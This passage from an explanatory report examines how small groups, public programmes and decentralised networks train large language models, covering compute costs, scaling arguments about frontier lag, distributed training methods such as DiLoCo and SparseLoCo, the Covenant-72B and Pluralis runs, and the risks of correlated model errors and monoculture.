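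They also avoided unusual designs. Dial explains that if the design had been very different from the earlier models, those models would no longer have been evidence that training would be stable. A group given one chance at a large run has good reason to build a conventional model, which probably makes new models less varied than the number of independent teams would suggest.

The 535B model still needs post-training before it is useful as an assistant. Snowball, the smaller Marin model released in October, gives some idea of what to expect. It has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and training it on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $270,000 at $2 per H100-hour. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts it level with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family from August 2025, and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer also notes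 that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public. Other new labs buy such data from brokers, but Marin chose not to.

### A trillion parameters on a shared supercomputer

Domyn, an Italian AI company, is working with two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation on a still larger model. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers, selected their consortium, EUROPA, in its Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The consortium must build an open mixture-of-experts model with at least 400 billion parameters that handles all 24 official EU languages and complies with the EU AI Act.

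JUPITER is a public supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, that hundreds of scientific projects share. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes tests there of a model with 952 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. One copy of the model fills 384 chips, which must constantly exchange data over a network 36 times slower than the link between each chip and its own processor. At first, each chip handled only 90 tokens a second. The engineers raised this to about 1,300 by rearranging the work so that the chips had less to send each other and by moving some intermediate results into the processors' memory.

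One copy would have needed more than 16 years to process 18 trillion tokens at the original speed, but would need about 14 months at the new speed. Ten copies in parallel might finish in six weeks if they didn't slow each other down, but they would occupy 3,840 of JUPITER's roughly 24,000 chips. Simpson's tests measured speed, so they show that training is feasible on this machine but not how good the model will be.

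### Who provides the chips

| Model | Source of the computing | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Cost at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2, a non-profit | 32 billion (all) | 5.5 trillion | $2.75 million, with post-training |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public supercomputer | 70 billion (all) | 15 trillion | $14 million |
| Marin Snowball | Google's chips | 67 billion (2 billion) | 10 trillion | $270,000 |
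| Marin 535B | Gift from the Huang foundation | 535 billion (23 billion) | 18 trillion | $5.6 million |
| EUROPA | European public supercomputer | 952 billion (33 billion) | Speed tests only | – |

None of these projects has to recover its computing costs from customers. Startups that pretrain their own models depend on investors. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a run that cost about $4 million, but the company had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars and spent years on research.

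Both American non-profits have relied on money from NVIDIA or its co-founder. Ai2 received $152 million for open models and the machines to train them, with $77 million from NVIDIA and the rest from the US National Science Foundation. Marin's largest run depended on the fortune of NVIDIA's co-founder. NVIDIA sells chips, so it benefits when more people train models. This support may therefore last, but neither group controls whether it does.

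Universities' own clusters are much smaller. Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* reports that the first dedicated large run on the university's Marlowe cluster used 192 H100s for a 32B model. Those chips would need about 20 months to repeat Marin's 535B pretraining.

### What public schemes give out

Most public computing schemes try to help many researchers a little. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers and teachers apply for time on government supercomputers, credits with cloud companies, or access to models and data. The pilot has supported hundreds of projects, and a typical one might fine-tune a model or test how it behaves. A government task force recommended in 2023 that the full programme get $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing in 2023.

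Ai2's grant, also funded partly by the National Science Foundation, instead gives one team a cluster for several years and relies on that team to publish everything. Other groups can then use the results rather than repeat the experiments, but they have no say in what Ai2 trains.

In Europe, startups and small companies can apply to EuroHPC for up to 5,000 GPU-hours to try something out, or up to 50,000 through a faster procedure for experienced users. They have to compete for larger amounts. The smallest pretraining run priced earlier, for a model with 8.6 billion parameters, takes about 29,000 H100-hours, so 50,000 hours on H100s would cover it. Marin's 535B run would need about 2.8 million.

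EuroHPC made bigger awards in an earlier challenge in 2024, when four companies shared 8 million hours. Each received 2 million hours, close to the number Marin needed, but on older chips with less than half the H100's peak speed. Tan and colleagues argue that Europe's grants produced good models for particular languages but divided the computing so finely that no project had enough for a frontier model. European projects such as the EUROPA consortium have since moved towards models that cover many languages at once.

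The European Commission's planned AI gigafactories would be far larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at 25 per cent utilisation, one gigafactory could do Marin's pretraining in a little over a day, and the frontier-scale run priced earlier at $1.1 billion in about eight months. Small groups can't count on getting that much computing time. The Commission plans to build the gigafactories in partnership with private companies, which will want paying customers, and public researchers will still have to compete for whatever share governments reserve.

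### How many months behind?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. It measured how long open models took to match each new high score on a scale that combined many benchmarks. In August 2025, it had estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

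Both estimates are more than a year old and depend on benchmarks. A developer can tune a small model for well-known tests, so it may do worse on unfamiliar work than its score suggests. Running a model at home is also much easier than training it, which someone else has already done on a large cluster.

The short open-weight lag is also a poor measure of what small groups can do, because most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Z.ai's research compute for a single year cost about 80 times as much as the Olmo 3 run. Snowball is a better indicator of what a small group can do by itself. It trails open-weight models of its own size by about a year, and those models trail the closed frontier. Marin is therefore more than a year behind the leading companies, though the two lags can't simply be added because Epoch compared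 models of every size.

A small group can therefore offer its users a model much closer to the frontier by adapting a Chinese one than by training its own. It then depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' parameters.

### Will the gap close?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, distinguishes two effects of better training methods. If researchers find a way to train equally good models with half the computation, a small group can afford a model that used to cost twice its budget. This is the access effect. A frontier developer can use the same discovery to train a better model than anyone has made before, which is the performance effect. Small groups can therefore train increasingly capable models, but the largest spenders get each new capability first.

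Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) expect the lead itself to shrink. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, they start from the finding that a model's loss falls more and more slowly as computation grows. A common form of the relationship is

loss = E + A × C^(−α),

where *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, *C* is the effective computation, including gains in efficiency, and *A* and *α* are constants measured from experiments. Everything above *E* is avoidable loss.

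If *α* is 0.15, which is close to published estimates, and the leader has 1,000 times the follower's computation, the leader's avoidable loss is about 35 per cent of the follower's. The gap is then 65 per cent of the follower's avoidable loss. If the follower's effective computation grows 100-fold while the leader's advantage in computation grows from a thousand to a million, the follower's avoidable loss halves and the leader's falls to 6 per cent of the follower's original level. The gap shrinks from 65 to 44 per cent of that level, even though the leader is much further ahead in computation. Eventually the follower has so little avoidable loss left that no amount of extra computation can give the leader a much lower loss.

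Both theories say that a given ability gets cheaper over time, and recent evidence clearly supports this. Karpathy calculates that the cost of a GPT-2-level model fell about 600-fold in seven years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public training recipe and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models another 3.7 times. Small groups can download the public versions of both improvements. Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the computation, for around $500,000. Other small groups will benefit from that only if Magic's methods spread.

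Magic's results also support Gundlach and colleagues' main premise. The company trained a series of models, each with about ten times the computation of the one before, and measured their loss on private code. The first tenfold increase cut the loss by 0.024 bits per byte, the second by 0.020 and the third by 0.008. The third increase also brought the smallest gain on research papers and mathematics problems.

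Yet progress at OpenAI has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a trend to the losses OpenAI published for 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The losses are plotted against release dates rather than computation, so they don't contradict the formula. OpenAI may have increased its effective computation fast enough to outrun the diminishing returns for now. But a theory that predicts a shrinking lead assumes that the leaders' progress will slow at some point, and OpenAI's hasn't yet.

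The acceleration also means that open-weight models could stay three months behind and still be further behind in ability than they were in 2025. A model three months behind had a loss about 0.006 higher at OpenAI's old pace, and would have a loss 0.039 higher at the new one.

Even a small difference in loss may matter a lot in practice. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent, so that they look almost the same on single questions. On a task of 500 steps where any mistake means failure, the first succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time and the second about 61 per cent. Agents that can check and correct their work fail less often, but long tasks still tend to magnify small differences. Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to think that loss tracks useful abilities, and their argument is most convincing for short tasks, such as translating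 a letter, where a cheap model may soon be as good as anyone needs.

Developments in 2026 so far fit Pilz and colleagues' account better than Gundlach and colleagues'. Small groups can train models that they couldn't have trained two years ago, while the leaders have used their larger budgets to speed up. Gundlach and colleagues may still be right about the longer run, because the leaders can't keep multiplying their spending every year.

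## Can many small contributors pool their computers to train a large model?

A group that can't get donated or public chips could try decentralised training, in which computers with many different owners train one model together over the ordinary internet. A run that finished in early 2026 produced a 72-billion-parameter model this way, so the method works. But it used about a thousandth of the computation of a frontier-scale run, and each contributor needed a server that few individuals could afford.

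### The bandwidth problem

A developer with many chips usually gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and different text to work on. After every batch of text, each group calculates how the parameters should change, and the groups average these changes, called gradients, to keep all the copies identical. This cycle can take less than a second inside a data centre, but it would take much longer over a typical home connection, which uploads only about 60 megabits a second.

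Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long the exchanges would take at that speed for a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. With 63 million tokens in a batch, the copies have to synchronise about 235,000 times. Each parameter's change takes up 32 bits and the data has to travel both ways, so one exchange takes

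2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or a little over eight days. All 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. If the group wanted each exchange to finish within ten minutes, it could train a model of at most about 600 million parameters.

Home computers also vary in speed, and their owners switch them off without warning. Epoch AI thinks good engineering can handle both problems, and considers bandwidth the more serious obstacle.

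### Many steps between exchanges

The simplest remedy is to synchronise less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, adapted federated training, in which separate sites train copies of one model and average the results. Each worker, which may be one machine or a small cluster, trains alone for *H* steps, usually hundreds. The *k* workers then average how far they have moved from the shared parameters θ:

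Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ),

where θᵢ stands for the parameters that worker *i* ended up with. Ordinary federated training would simply adopt the averaged parameters. DiLoCo instead passes Δ to a second algorithm with momentum, which also continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds.

With *H* at 500, the workers exchange data 500 times less often. That would cut the 5,300 years to about eleven.

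The copies drift apart while they train alone, so averaging them might ruin the model. Douillard and colleagues tested whether it did, using eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary training with the same computation and an exchange at every step reached 15.30. A single worker that trained for eight times as long did better than both, at 14.72. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

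Adding workers helped much less after the first eight. Going from eight to 64 used eight times as much computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The largest model tested had 400 million parameters, so the results don't show whether the method would work for a model a hundred times larger.

### Sending only the largest changes

Workers can also make each exchange smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a method called SparseLoCo, in which workers still train alone for many steps but then send only a small part of the result. Let Δ be a worker's starting parameters minus its parameters at the end of the round, and let *e* be what it failed to send in earlier rounds. The worker calculates

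total = βe + Δ

message = Q(Top-k(total))

new *e* = total − message.

Top-k keeps only the largest changes and Q rounds them to very low precision. The factor β, set at 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly. All the workers then apply the average of the messages:

new θ = θ − α × average message,

where α sets the size of the step.

Keeping the leftovers, known as error feedback, stops small but steady changes from getting lost. Suppose one parameter changes by 0.1 every round, and only totals above 0.25 are large enough to send. The total is 0.1 after the first round, 0.195 after the second and about 0.285 after the third, when the worker sends it.

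SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes from each. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block at the usual 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, which is 146 times as much. Lidin and colleagues also had workers exchange messages only every 30 steps. Together with the compression, this cut the data each worker sent by a factor of about 4,400. For the DeepSeek-sized model, that would cut 5,300 years to a little over one. The real figure would be higher, because each worker has to download a separate message from every other worker.

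### Splitting the model by layers

In both methods, every worker holds the entire model. At 32 bits each, 8.6 billion parameters take up 34 gigabytes, and training needs more memory on top of that. A good gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Contributors with such cards can instead divide the model among them. One machine holds the first few layers, processes some text and passes its results to a machine with the next few layers. After the last layer, the corrections pass back through the machines in reverse order.

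The machines now exchange the intermediate results for each piece of text instead of changes to the parameters. The model in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) represents each token by 5,120 numbers between layers. A passage of 4,096 tokens comes to 671 million bits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. A contributor's machine needed only about 0.3 seconds for its share of the computing, so it would have spent most of its time waiting.

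They restricted the model's design so that every layer can change a token's numbers only along the same 51 or so directions, out of 5,120 possible ones. The sender transmits 51 coordinates per token, and the receiver can reconstruct all 5,120 numbers exactly. This cuts the transfer time to about 0.03 seconds. The restriction makes the model less flexible, leaving it with 8.6 billion trainable parameters instead of about 12 billion. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that earlier restricted models performed about as well as standard ones at the 8-billion-parameter scale.

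Splitting a model by layers gets easier as the model grows. If the number of values per token doubles, the machines have twice as much to send but four times as much arithmetic to do, so the connection is less likely to slow them down. But a larger model may need more machines in the chain, and each one adds a delay.

### Reinforcement learning with scattered machines

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, and a machine doing this only has to send back text. It also needs regular copies of the updated model, but it can keep working with a version a few steps out of date while the next one downloads.

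Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest example Epoch AI found of contributors pooling computers to train a model. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and other machines used those attempts to train the 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts took four times as much computing as the training. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so the run didn't create a new lineage of models. The company trained its larger model, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

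### Covenant-72B

Before 2026, the organisers of the largest decentralised pretraining runs chose who could take part. Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged results for about eight minutes. Another company, Nous Research, organised the training of the 40-billion-parameter Consilience.

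Covenant AI opened its run to anyone with the right hardware. Its model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. This is the $1.1 million run in the earlier price table. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training followed by an exchange. Up to 20 participants contributed to a round, 16.9 on average, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Given the amount of text each participant processed per round, the run needed about 5,500 rounds, or roughly 80 days.

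Anyone can join and earn cryptocurrency for contributing, so participants could send in worthless or copied work. Covenant AI used a program called a validator to score contributions. It applied a participant's proposed change to the model and measured whether the model then predicted a small sample of text better. It also checked whether the change helped more with other text than with the text assigned to that participant. If so, the participant had probably copied someone else's work and got a negative score. The validator also scaled down unusually large changes so that nobody could dominate the average. Typically, 24 machines submitted work and the validator used the work from 17.

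The table compares the result with two earlier decentralised models and two models trained in data centres. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Consilience (40B) | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it trained | Internet | Internet | Internet | Data centre | Data centre |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
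| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| Completing a description (HellaSwag) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
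| Knowledge of 57 subjects (MMLU) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is far better than the earlier decentralised models. Consilience's score on the last test, which has four options per question, is what guessing would give. Covenant-72B beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2 on two, and it used a little over half of LLaMA-2's training computation.

But LLaMA-2 came out in 2023 and K2 in 2024, and public training data has improved since then. Covenant-72B was also trained on some worked instructions at the end of pretraining, which can raise scores on this kind of test. Better data may therefore have hidden a loss of quality from the decentralised method. Training the same model on the same text in a data centre would test this. Lidin and colleagues report favourable small-scale comparisons of that kind, but none with 72 billion parameters.

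Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it was "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Covenant AI post-trained a chat version separately from the decentralised run, and this version solved 26 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems. Olmo 3.1 did far better on a similar test with fewer than half as many parameters, though it had much more post-training.

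The hardware requirement also limited who could join the run. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are newer and faster than the H100. An average round used about 135 of these chips, or roughly 17 small professional installations.

The connections may have been unusual too. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds on average, with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second and downloads to 500. Those figures are inconsistent, because at the stated compression each message was about 2 gigabytes, which takes more than two minutes to upload at that speed. Downloading 19 other messages would take about ten more. Perhaps the limits applied to each chip or were in megabytes. Either would make the connections eight times as fast, and few homes can upload at nearly 900 megabits a second.

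### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research, the company behind Agora, used equipment that more people own. It trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Contributors needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits a second. Over the 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, just over half with one of two top gaming cards and the rest with more expensive professional cards.

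Pluralis divided the model into seven stages and placed several machines in each. Machines in the same stage hold copies of the same layers, so they have to average their parameters with each other. In an earlier Pluralis run, which used more than 1,700 consumer cards, Snewin says machines sometimes managed to average with only a tenth of their partners. In the new run, the machines averaged 5 per cent of their parameters every 20 steps and kept training as they did so. A machine that failed two of three consecutive exchanges shut itself down. New machines had to follow along for 500 steps, or about seven hours, before their work counted.

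This kept the run going while contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, training briefly got worse and then recovered without intervention.

Agora processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations that its chips could theoretically perform. That is 63 per cent of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre, which is impressive for such a mixed group of machines. But the run was small. About 26 H100s in one building could have processed the text just as fast, and renting them for 40 days would cost about $50,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

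The model learned nearly as well as a comparison model that Pluralis trained on a dedicated cluster. The comparison covers only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps. Because both models used the same compression, it measures the harm from unreliable machines but not any harm from compression.

Pluralis also ran the first and last stages alone, with 24 machines, and kept four more in each of the five middle stages. If those 20 were the same type as the others, the company supplied about 56 per cent of the computing power.

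This run was limited by how many machines the system could coordinate, not by a lack of volunteers. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 different clients that asked to join, but 404 never got in, mostly because Pluralis allowed only about 60 contributors at a time. Adding machines to a stage means that every exchange involves more partners and raises the risk that copies drift apart.

### Epoch AI's forecast and the runs since

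In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised training at frontier scale was probably feasible but that decentralised projects were unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

The case for feasibility depends on methods that nobody has fully combined. INTELLECT-1 used only two of them, exchanging changes to the model every 100 steps and sending them as 8-bit numbers. Sending only a quarter of the changes, as 4-bit numbers, would reduce its traffic eightfold, so the same connections could support a model eight times as large. Developers normally increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, so training that model would take 64 times as much computation. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most systems still address a single concern, so there should be room for improvement.

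More workers do reduce quality, however. Epoch AI takes its estimate from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), which measured how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. Going from one worker to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, a run with *n* workers needs

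1.5^(log₈ n)

times the computation of an ordinary run. For 10,000 workers the factor is about six. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with anything like that many, so this is only a rough guide.

Epoch AI then looked at growth. The computation in the largest decentralised runs had increased about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier, but the frontier was still about 1,000 times ahead. If the gap shrank fourfold every year, it would close in about five years. (Epoch AI says five and a half, presumably because it started from a slightly larger gap.)

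Epoch AI looked at how much computing other projects had attracted to judge whether such growth could last. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners, who earn money, own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same sum could pay for an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Volunteers alone might therefore match an older generation of frontier models, while a network that pays its members might support much larger training runs.

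From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised runs could grow between 50-fold and 5,000-fold, and that their rapid growth might last three to six years. That seems too long, because at 20-fold a year even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. After that, the gap with the frontier would start to widen again. This strengthens the conclusion that decentralised projects won't catch up soon.

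The runs published since then have been smaller than the trend predicted.

| Run | Parameters | Training computation | Machines at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 servers, 8 H100s each |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | – |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | About 17 servers, 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | About 60 contributors' and 44 of Pluralis's own |
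| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Early run, no total given | 48 A100s |

Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs of 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If compute grew 20-fold, as forecast, a run would reach about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when the forecast came out, used about a twentieth of the compute forecast for 2026.

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes an early pretraining run by the company Macrocosmos that split the model into 16 stages and reached about 65 per cent of the speed of a similar data-centre setup. According to TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training*, the run used 48 A100s, a chip from 2020, in five American data centres rather than in people's homes. Cruz reports that these chips achieved about 30 per cent of their peak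 speed. At that rate, they would need more than three years to do as much computation as it took to train Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI may also have overestimated the speed of the largest network, Covenant AI's. It estimated 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second, about a 300th of the speed of a frontier data centre. The published details of Covenant-72B imply about 7 × 10¹⁶, which would make the data centre more than 4,000 times as fast.

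One year is too short to show that the trend has ended, and a single large run could restore it. Marin's largest run so far, on donated chips, used about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Pooling is more attractive to groups that can't get donated chips. Governments would also find pooled training harder to supervise than a few large data centres.

### Who decides, who gets paid and who owns the model?

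Contributors to the Covenant AI and Pluralis training runs could choose only whether to take part. Covenant AI chose the web text, a model design in the style of Meta's Llama 3 and a tokenizer from Google. It lengthened the training schedule when fewer participants joined than expected, and reduced the size of the shared updates when progress stalled near the end. Pluralis chose the data and design of its model and decided which stage each machine joined.

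Covenant AI's validator enforced this uniformity. A participant who thought the model needed more medical text, and trained on that, would probably have scored badly for neglecting the assigned data. The seventy participants therefore produced a single model based on one set of choices.

Covenant AI built its run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency, TAO, so the payments depended on an outside party. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, a month after publishing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of stopping payments to Covenant AI's parts of the network, shutting down some of its infrastructure, and keeping effective control of the network while claiming he no longer ran it.

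Steeves denied having such influence, according to index.vn. The site also reports that Bittensor's governance documents give the highest level of access to three employees of the foundation behind the network, alongside a senate. Whoever is right about the motives, contributors' income could depend on a few people they hadn't chosen. It also depended on the price of TAO, which fell 15 per cent within two hours of Covenant AI's announcement.

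Steeves's replacement project, Teutonic, pays people differently. Contestants try to improve the current best model, and TAO Daily reports that the winner receives all the rewards until someone beats their model. This might encourage more experiments with training methods. But every contestant must use the same architecture, and the validators judge only how well a model predicts a sample of text, so the contest favors improving one model over developing different kinds. Steeves promised a model with a trillion parameters, but the project started with one that had 0.9 billion. Teutonic has since released a base model, with a note that nobody has independently reproduced its benchmark results.

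The groups behind the two main runs also differ over who should own the resulting model. Covenant AI released its model under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it, including people who contributed nothing. That makes it hard to pay contributors out of the model's earnings, since any company can sell access to the same model.

Pluralis wants contributors to own the model collectively. If each participant holds only some of the layers, nobody can run the model without the others, and the group could charge for access. Avraham and colleagues describe a public ranking of contributors but don't explain how the group would divide income or make decisions. Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved copies of each stage every 500 steps, so it could have put the whole model together, though an ordinary contributor couldn't. Avraham and colleagues nevertheless write that no single party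 ever has all the weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way to train and run a model without the full weights ever being in one place.

An unextractable model might give contributors a reason to join without a donor or a cryptocurrency. It would also be much harder to adapt, because contributors who disagreed with its owners couldn't download and retrain it, as they can with Covenant AI's Covenant-72B. They would have to persuade the owners or train a new model from scratch.

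## Would more model makers produce models that differ?

The seventy or so participants in Covenant AI's run trained one model. If each had trained a separate one, the models would probably still have been much alike. Researchers find that models from rival companies tend to fail on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer. They disagree about how much of this overlap comes from shared data and base models, which new makers could change, and how much from some questions being hard for any model.

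### What a second model is worth

Suppose a clinic uses one model to check another, and each gets a fraction *p* of questions wrong. The correlation between their failures is

ρ = (P(both wrong) − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p)),

which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two models each fail on 10 per cent of questions (*p*) and the correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.6, both fail on 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4 per cent of questions, compared with 1 per cent if their failures were independent. The second model then correctly answers only 36 per cent of the questions the first gets wrong, instead of 90 per cent.

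Adding more models helps less than one might hope. If every pair among *n* models has correlation ρ, averaging their answers is as informative as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to pick out software that matters for cryptography. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five were worth about 1.6 independent models. At that correlation a thousand models would be worth only 1.9, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. Another maker therefore adds very little unless its model is less like the others than they are like each other.

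*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that correlations between pairs of models can also hide how often every model fails at once. For example, three models might each get two questions wrong on a four-question test, with exactly one mistake in common between each pair. That mistake may be on the same question for every pair, so that all three models fail on it, or on a different question for each pair, so that at least one model is always right. The correlation between any two models' errors is zero in both cases, but no method of choosing among the models' answers can help on a question they all get wrong.

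### How a better shared model can leave everyone worse off

A shared model can do harm even when it is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

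In an invented example, firms choose among three applicants, one of them outstanding. A firm's own ranking puts that person first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. The algorithm's figures are 70, 15 and 15 per cent. Each firm hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
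|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5 per cent chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 44 per cent if neither had adopted it. Together, they hire that applicant 85 per cent of the time instead of 88. When the algorithm ranks the applicant third, both firms miss out, whereas a second firm with its own ranking might have hired the applicant the first firm missed.

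The general theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own judgement, that both firms will adopt even though this leaves them jointly worse off. To find it, Kleinberg and Raghavan start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms. If its rival uses this algorithm, a firm would rather keep its own independent ranking. They then raise the algorithm's accuracy until the firm would do equally well by switching. At that point, the firm would be better off if its rival went back to using its own, less accurate judgement.

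A much better algorithm would avoid this problem. If it ranked the right person first 80 per cent of the time and third only 10 per cent, the two firms would hire that person 90 per cent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there isn't grave.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by having 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulating the hiring. Among firms that used models, those that all used the same one were the worst at hiring the best applicants, as the theory predicts. Firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, but in this case accuracy mattered more than diversity.

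Applicants who got jobs under a single shared model tended to get ones they preferred, because a favoured applicant receives several offers, but more applicants got no job. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these people were presumably unsuited to the job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply to such worries, also questions whether monoculture makes this kind of exclusion more likely.

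### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues also used two public collections of test results, one with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. If models guessed randomly among the wrong options, they would match 13 per cent of the time in the first collection and 33 per cent in the second. On average, they matched 42 and 60 per cent of the time.

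Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than if they guessed at random. But this can hardly explain every pair. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

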